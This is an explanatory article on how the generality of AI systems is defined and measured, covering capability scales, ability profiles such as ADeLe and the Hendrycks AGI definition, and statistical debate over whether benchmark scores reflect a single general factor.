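# Generality in AI systems and its relation to automation and catastrophic risk

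## What is the difference between a general AI system and a narrow tool?

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how many different kinds of task it can do or learn to do. A narrow tool does one task or one small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Developers train a general-purpose model without a single intended task, and people can use it for many. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the far end of this range, and most researchers use the term for a system at least as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks.

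Generality matters to policy because of two disputed claims: that broader systems displace human labour faster than narrow tools do, and that they carry more risk of catastrophe, whether through misuse or loss of control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, write only of a "hypothesized link" between generality and the replacement of labour. They also expect general systems to spread risks from one domain to another, which they think highly specialised systems are unlikely to do. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, treats it as an open question whether more general systems bring higher risks than familiar specialised ones. The investigators also ask whether a general system of limited ability is safer than a less general one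 of higher ability, a comparison that assumes breadth and ability can vary separately.

### Breadth, skill and autonomy in three systems

Generality, capability level and autonomy can vary separately. Capability level is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete within a given kind. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts over many steps without a person approving them. A Go program, a protein-structure predictor and a language-model agent differ on all three.

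DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, but it plays nothing else. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places it at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it an intermediate level of autonomy.

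AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It takes the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, and returns the coordinates of the atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Working out a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Few AI systems exceed human ability by so much at a useful task, but AlphaFold does only that task. It has little autonomy on the definition above, since a scientist supplies a sequence, receives a structure and decides what to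 do next, but Morris and colleagues, who define autonomy by how people and machines divide the work, put the use of AI for protein folding near the top of their scale.

A language-model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal in a series of steps, using other software such as a web browser or a command line. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the word "agent" has no standard meaning: OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. The same agent may draft a contract, repair a program and compare insurance quotes, but its skill varies from task to task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, describes performance as uneven. Heise's news article on the review, *AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the example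 of models that excel in complex settings but fail at counting objects.

### What a system can do now and what it can learn to do

The definition of generality covers both present ability and the ability to learn, and a system can have much more of one than the other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is an example. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one learning method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses those numbers to pick moves, and the program plays against itself, at first almost at random. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search selected and its estimate better matches the actual result.

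The researchers gave AlphaZero no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. They used the same network design and settings for every game, except for one setting that depends on the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. In a 100-game match against each program, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

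Yet Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Such a network lacks transfer, which is improvement on one task as a result of training on another. AlphaZero's training method was therefore more general than any network it produced. Adding a fourth game would have required writing down its rules and paying for a new training run, which for the first three games involved about 5,000 specialised chips generating practice games. The effort and resources needed to apply an existing system to one more task are called the adaptation cost. With a language model, adaptation sometimes takes only a written request, perhaps with a few worked examples.

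Morris and colleagues count a system as general only if it can learn new skills, arguing that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. This is sensible, but it leaves room for confusion between a system that learns a new task from a short request and one that learns it only after engineers retrain it. The difference matters for both labour and misuse because it determines who can extend the system and how much that costs.

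### Why "general" is a matter of degree

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for classifying AI systems that has shaped much of the later discussion. Its rows rank performance, from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults) to "Superhuman" (better than every human). Its columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classed AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", and judged that no system had yet reached "Competent AGI".

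In Morris and colleagues' scheme, generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance, so whether a system counts as general depends on that standard. The chatbots of September 2023 were general by the standard of an unskilled person, but they met the standard of the median skilled adult on only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. For those tasks, Morris and colleagues also list leading language models under "Competent Narrow AI". They leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master.

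Classifying AI systems only as narrow or general doesn't show that a self-driving car is broader than a Go program and narrower than a chatbot. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) added a class between narrow and general, "Broad", for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the two classes with five levels of generality above a null value. They applied their scale to four systems and rated autonomy separately, from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full).

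| Level of generality | What the system can do | Systems rated, with level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no carry-over even to closely related ones | AlphaGo (A.3) |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car (A.4) |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 (A.2); Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (A.3) |
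| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None |

A more autonomous system is not necessarily more general. Waymo's car has the highest autonomy of the four but only drives, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, covers many subjects and has the lowest. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 that can operate a computer, have the same level of autonomy but are two levels apart in generality. AlphaZero's place on the generality scale is ambiguous because a single trained network belongs at G.1, while the method fits G.2, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give board games as the example.

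Five levels are still coarse, and placing a system at G.4 requires an agreed list of human cognitive domains, which the scale does not supply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single grade with a profile that scores a system on each of ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and learning. A profile can show that a system is strong in nine faculties and weak in one. Burnell and colleagues expect that such a system would be unable to do some things that most people can do.

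### How one model comes to do many tasks

A language model's breadth starts with its training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with narrow tools, whose developers begin with a specific task. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default collects past loan applications and their outcomes, then trains a model to predict the outcomes from the applications. The resulting model can perform only that task.

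A general-purpose model does not start with such a task. In pretraining, its developers take a very large body of text, hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Good guesses about arbitrary sentences depend on grammar, facts, styles and patterns of argument, and during training the model forms an internal representation of words that is useful for other purposes too. Wang and colleagues set aside whether this representation amounts to a grasp of meaning, since the model's usefulness for tasks nobody trained it on does not depend on the answer.

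The same model can then do different jobs, such as translating a letter or summarising it, depending on the user's instructions. Further training can improve it on chosen tasks. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Such refinement after pretraining now accounts for a growing share of progress, according to Heise's account of the international review. A company can refine an existing model in this way without knowing how the original developer built it.

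Software tools also extend what a model can do. A browser gives it access to current information, and a command line lets it run the programs it writes. Burnell and colleagues therefore argue for testing the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions and tools. They concede that, awkwardly, the ability credited to a model then depends on those instructions and tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

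The practical difference is mainly how much work it takes to adapt the system to a new task. Engineers usually have to rebuild a task-specific model from scratch, whereas they need only adjust a general-purpose one. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers can reuse narrow models for related tasks but seldom do, because starting again is simpler. They still class a general-purpose model as general-purpose after a bank has fine-tuned it for a narrow use such as predicting defaults.

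### Automation and catastrophic risk

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as checking an invoice. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Automation happens when a machine completes a task that a person was previously paid to do. Displacement is the resulting loss of jobs or hours, net of any work created by new demand and new tasks. For example, a translation agency automates drafting when software starts writing the first drafts. If lower prices bring in enough new clients, its translators may work as many hours as before, on revision. Revision would then be a bottleneck task, which is a task that people still do and that limits the output of an otherwise automated process.

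Being able to replace labour is also different from actually replacing it. Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system could do, because law, custom and cost can keep a capable system out of use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include disruption of labour markets. Catastrophic misuse is the extreme form of malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The usual measure of an AI system's contribution is uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

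The review classes loss of control as a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An ordinary accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a barrier, does not meet this definition because the car's operator can still recall the fleet.

Morris and colleagues link these dangers to particular cells of their grid. They expect job displacement at "Expert AGI" and extreme risks mostly at the two levels above it. They think the danger from narrow systems at every level, even superhuman ones, comes more from what people do with them than from the systems themselves. This is weak evidence because it is a 2023 forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

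### Three properties that have risen together

Testing either claim is hard because recent systems have gained breadth, capability level and autonomy at the same time. This is partly a matter of definition. If breadth is the number of tasks on which a system meets some standard, then a system that improves generally will meet the standard on more tasks and count as broader. Some engineering changes also increase more than one property. Access to a browser, for example, lets a model do new kinds of task and take more steps on its own. Developers also grant more autonomy to more capable systems. Morris and colleagues say that advances in capability "unlock" higher autonomy without determining it, and they describe the two as correlated.

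Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy, but they rate both systems G.3 in generality. The later system is still broader, because it can operate a computer and the earlier one could not, but the increase is too small to register on the scale. Someone relying only on the ratings could therefore attribute any difference in the systems' effects to autonomy, when breadth may also have contributed.

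Suppose firms with language-model agents cut more working hours than firms that once bought invoice-scanning software. The agents are broader than the scanners, but they may also read invoices more accurately and need fewer approvals, and either advantage could explain the cuts. Similarly, if a newer model gives more help with a dangerous task in a safety test than an older one, breadth may not be the reason. Systems in which breadth, skill and autonomy don't all occur together are more informative: AlphaFold has skill without breadth, Waymo's car has autonomy without breadth, and ChatGPT-3.5 had breadth with little autonomy. But these systems also differ in many other ways, such as whether they act in the physical world. A cleaner comparison would restrict a model to one task in some workplaces, leave the same model unrestricted in others, and require the same approvals in both.

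## How is the breadth of an AI system measured?

An average test score is a poor guide to breadth. Two systems could each answer half the questions in a large test, one by answering every easy question and no hard ones, the other by answering everything about law and nothing about chemistry. A better measure has to account for which tasks a system completes, which requires ordering tasks by difficulty or sorting them into kinds.

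### Success plotted against difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, describe a system by its agent characteristic curve, which plots how often the system succeeds at tasks of each difficulty. The curve usually falls as difficulty increases. They take the area under the curve as the system's capability and the steepness of its fall as the system's generality. They adapted the curve from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that estimates people's ability from the difficulty of the questions they get right.

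Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of tasks at each. System A completes every task on levels 1 to 5 and none above, so its curve of success rate against difficulty drops from 100% to zero after level 5. System B completes half the tasks on every level, so its curve is flat. The area under the curve is 5 × 1 = 5 for A and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for B, so the two are equally capable on this measure, and both have an average score of 50%. But A can be relied on to complete a level 4 task, whereas B is as likely to fail as to succeed, even at level 1.

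The area is also more stable than the average. If the testers added ten more levels that neither system could do, both averages would fall to 25% but both areas would still be 5.

Real curves of success rate against difficulty are often too jagged to have a clear slope. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe et al., 2021) therefore replaces the slope with a quantity that works for a curve of any shape. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, capability is the area Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. A second integral, M = ∫h·ψ(h)dh, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. The spread of the curve is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. The spread is zero when the system completes every task up to difficulty Ψ and none harder.

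For system A, M is 12.5, so S = √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For system B, M is 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2. The table adds system C, which fails on the five easiest levels and succeeds on the five hardest. The last column shows generality rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

| System | Success rate | Average score | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
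| A | 100% on levels 1–5, 0% on levels 6–10 | 50% | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 50% on every level | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0% on levels 1–5, 100% on levels 6–10 | 50% | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

No real system is likely to be as extreme as C, but some resemble it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that ask for the missing letter in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall. They solved some hard series that fitted their pattern but failed on easy series that followed a different one, so they were less general than most of the people. In a test of object recognition, people and macaques always scored above 60% on the least distorted images, which none of the six neural networks did.

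Capability and generality in this sense can vary separately. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a correlation between −0.2 and 0.2 in nine of their 13 analyses of people, other animals and machines. The largest correlation, 0.92, came from the object recognition test, and they suspect the test's design produced it.

A system can have a steep curve without being broad. A chess program that solved every chess problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would have a perfect curve on a test of chess problems. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure does not capture performance across very different areas. Using a test that covers many areas helps only partly. If half the questions at each level were about law and half about chemistry, a system that knew only law would have the same flat curve as system B, and so would a system that got a random half of the questions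 right in each subject.

The result also depends on how researchers define difficulty. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate their measure with a simulated agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal, and they define a grid's difficulty as the chance that an agent moving at random would fail. There is no similarly simple way to compare the difficulty of preparing a tax return with that of writing a poem. The choice of definition matters even within one task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two definitions of difficulty to rank the generality of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, and each definition put a different program first.

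In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that language models should be evaluated on the basis of the curve, because two models can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest. This is a good argument against relying on averages, but their proposal still requires somebody to choose a diverse and representative sample of tasks.

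### Scoring a system on human mental abilities

One way to measure breadth is to test an AI system on the range of mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

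| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Everyday physics, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
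| Storing long-term memories | Using a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Finding the path through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, judging rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

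GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seventeen of those points came from reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and the other 13 came from abilities that GPT-4 already had to some degree. The increase therefore reflects both greater breadth and greater skill, but not autonomy, which the score does not measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 points and still have a form of amnesia because it has no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. How the scores are combined matters at least as much as the weights, since both models would get zero if their ten scores were multiplied instead of added.

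Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that developers use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's input so the model doesn't need to remember it from last week. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. A search tool can also supply facts that the model would otherwise get wrong. Someone who sees only the finished work may think the model is broader than it is. But a company that wants the work done may not care whether the ability is in the model or in the software around it.

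The choice of a human theory is more contentious. Hendrycks and colleagues defend it by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for machines but that "working memory" and "processing speed" tell us little about them. Those last two account for a fifth of the points in the Hendrycks profile. A theory built on differences between people may also leave out abilities that nearly every adult has to the same degree, and a machine could lack one of those.

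The grading is also partly a matter of opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but no fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to give different scores. Their examples are in English. They also say the score does not directly predict automation, for which tests on paid work are more relevant.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, developed a method called ADeLe that in effect gives each system many characteristic curves instead of one. They began with 18 scales for what a question may require. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two account for how unusual and how long a question is. Length matters because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, even though they don't require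 better mathematics.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. They compared a sample of its ratings with levels that five people had agreed on, and the correlation averaged 0.86.

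To measure one ability, testers plot a system's success rate on a set of questions against the level of that ability the questions demand. They leave out questions that demand a higher level of another ability, since a system might otherwise fail a physics question because the mathematics was too hard. The system's ability score is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, scored 4.3 in the natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to calculate that score. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the percentage of correct answers would have dropped below 40%, but the ability score would still have been 4.3.

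The result is a profile of 18 abilities, measured on scales that do not depend on which other models the researchers test. Breadth is roughly the number of these abilities that exceed a chosen level. Among 15 models up to OpenAI's o1 (2024), scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information. They also did better on questions about what other people think, which surprised the researchers.

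A system's profile can be used to predict its failures. If its four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a task that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on the ratings and each system's results. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, forecasts for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks. A chart from the ADeLe Team instead gives the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 with guessing. For GPT-4o, it was 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data. Across all 15 models, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks.

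ADeLe's forecasts are evidence that its scales measure real properties of the systems. The Hendrycks profile has not had a comparable test. ADeLe can also explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

The ratings also revealed a weakness in the benchmarks. One set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. Most of the benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. A system could therefore do well on a large collection of popular tests and still have serious gaps in either area. Single-number measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, cannot show such gaps because they place every model on one scale.

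The first version of ADeLe contains only text, and few of its questions involve interaction or navigation. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they developed it, and they have called for newer versions.

### How uneven are the systems of 2026?

Published profiles have not kept up with new models, so nobody can reliably quantify how much broader the newest systems are. The main ADeLe results stop at o1, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The profiles do show that several gaps from 2023 had closed or narrowed by 2025. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, where GPT-4 had lost points. It also earned every available point for recognising speech, while GPT-4 could not process sound at all.

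Vision improved less. GPT-5 earned half the points for perceiving images and none for reasoning about them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined this weakness by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, each in both text and pictures. In one test, the player completes a grid of patterns with a piece missing. In another, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not yet held it.

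The best models matched or beat people on the text versions of all three tests. On the text pattern grids, people averaged about 44%, while GPT-5 scored 54% when it chose from a list of answers and about 60% when it wrote its own. The models generally did worse with pictures, but people did better on picture grids, averaging 81% in an earlier experiment.

In the box test, a score of 1 means the player found every token without a needless mistake, such as reopening a box already found empty. On the harder picture version, people scored 0.88 on average, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79, and several models scored close to zero. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures that contained no new information about the boxes. GPT-5 evidently had the ability to solve the puzzle but could not apply it reliably when given only pictures.

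Some models were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With that much variation, a user cannot tell beforehand whether the next attempt will work, much like the user of system B.

The human groups had only 9 to 11 people each. The newest model dates from late 2025, so the gap in picture tasks may have narrowed or closed since. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the models a full record of their earlier moves. This was a reasonable way to isolate reasoning from memory, but it means the good results are not evidence that the models can remember.

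Memory matters most for learning on the job. A new employee who is told on Monday how the firm lays out its balance sheets is expected to lay them out that way on Friday without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on tasks like this. Developers can save notes and feed them back to the model, but the model has to work from the notes each time, and someone has to make sure they include what matters.

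Some evidence suggests that the weakness in long-term learning remains. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* appeared after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The consultancy considers that Astra meets its own definition of an early stage of AGI, which requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. It also finds that current models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would have. This is a consultancy's opinion, not a test result, but it agrees with the earlier scores. A large gap in long-term learning seems likely, though its present size is unknown. Whether Astra counts as AGI also depends heavily on the definition, since Hendrycks and colleagues would require full marks in all ten abilities.

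None of these measurements covers physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, Morris and colleagues restrict their general column to non-physical tasks, and ADeLe uses text. A system could reach the top of any of these scales and still be unable to change a tyre or lift a patient. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. By their definitions, AGI could arrive well before Replacement AI.

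## Is general capability one ability or many separate skills?

Language models are better at some tasks than others, but a model that does well on one test usually does well on others too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general ability explained it. A single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests is called a general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern, which is well established in people, from the claim that one ability causes it, which psychologists still dispute. A general factor can appear without any such ability. For example, if each test draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of them, scores on all the tests will rise and fall together.

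If one ability underlies an AI model's performance on all the tests, a company that trains the model to program better will also make it better at law and chemistry, whether or not the company wants that. But if the skills are separate, the training will improve only its programming.

### How researchers look for a general factor

Researchers usually study this question with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component accounts for most of the variation in the table, a single number per model can replace most of the columns.

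The first component's share of the variance depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate and how many there are. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With four benchmarks, it is 25% if they are uncorrelated and 92.5% if every correlation is 0.9. If every correlation is 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four benchmarks but only 51% with 40, so shares from tables of different sizes are not directly comparable.

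The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's general capability. It is designed to compare old and new models, which may have few tests in common because benchmarks become too easy and fall out of use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, describes linking the benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them.

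Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

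Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

### How much does one number explain?

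Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's ECI is a good guide to its scores on individual benchmarks, which would not be true if the benchmarks had little in common. In a separate principal component analysis of the same data, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model could score highly on it only by doing well on most benchmarks. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch estimated these from the closest matches in the data, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

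Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

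The second component in Epoch's analysis was only slightly larger than expected from random data. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this pattern reflects Anthropic's deliberate focus on coding and other work done over many steps.

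Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He grouped models into four periods and compared their scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short computer programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
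| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On Krakauer's interpretation, the factor was strongest when every company took the same approach of training larger models on more text. It weakened as companies began to specialise, especially once some trained models to reason at length before answering.

The last figure is weak evidence because, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models on four benchmarks are too few for a significance test. In his somewhat better comparison on five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, but each period had only seven models. The tests were also becoming too easy. When all the leading models score above 90%, the differences between them are small and partly random, which lowers the correlations even if the models still share one ability.

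Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. After removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he concluded that gains in one skill come partly at the expense of another. This doesn't follow, because the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks of equal spread, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming. This is more informative, since it suggests that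 some skills are closer to each other than to the rest.

### Why correlations exaggerate a shared ability

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. This alone can produce a strong general factor, even across unrelated skills.

Suppose four models come out in one year and score 20 or 30 on a law test and 20 or 30 on a coding test, in every combination. A model's law score doesn't help predict its coding score, so the correlation is zero. A few years later, four new models score 70 or 80 on each test, again in every combination, and the correlation among them is also zero. But across all eight models, the correlation is 0.96 and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. This could happen even if the developers had separate teams for law and coding that shared no work.

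Real data have the same problem. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so their order can vary more from test to test.

The usual remedy is to subtract the part of each score that release date predicts and repeat the analysis on what is left. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger, more recent sample from July 2026, with scores on 12 benchmarks for each of 96 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to about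 60%.

A general factor therefore survives the adjustment, but this doesn't prove that models have a single general ability. Companies often release a large model and a smaller one at about the same time, and the smaller one is usually worse at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied openly available models whose size is public and found that the dominant factor in their scores seemed to be largely a stand-in for size. Size could matter because it raises one underlying ability, or because it gives a model room for more separate skills. The adjustment can also remove too much. As Zhu notes, the trend in scores over time includes real progress, so if one ability has been rising steadily, subtracting the trend removes some of that ability's effect on the scores.

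### One ability or many purchases

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can't improve a model at one task without improving it at the rest. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

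The history of AI includes examples of both separate skills and general ability. AlphaGo's skill at Go was no use for anything else, but early large language models learned to predict words in ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

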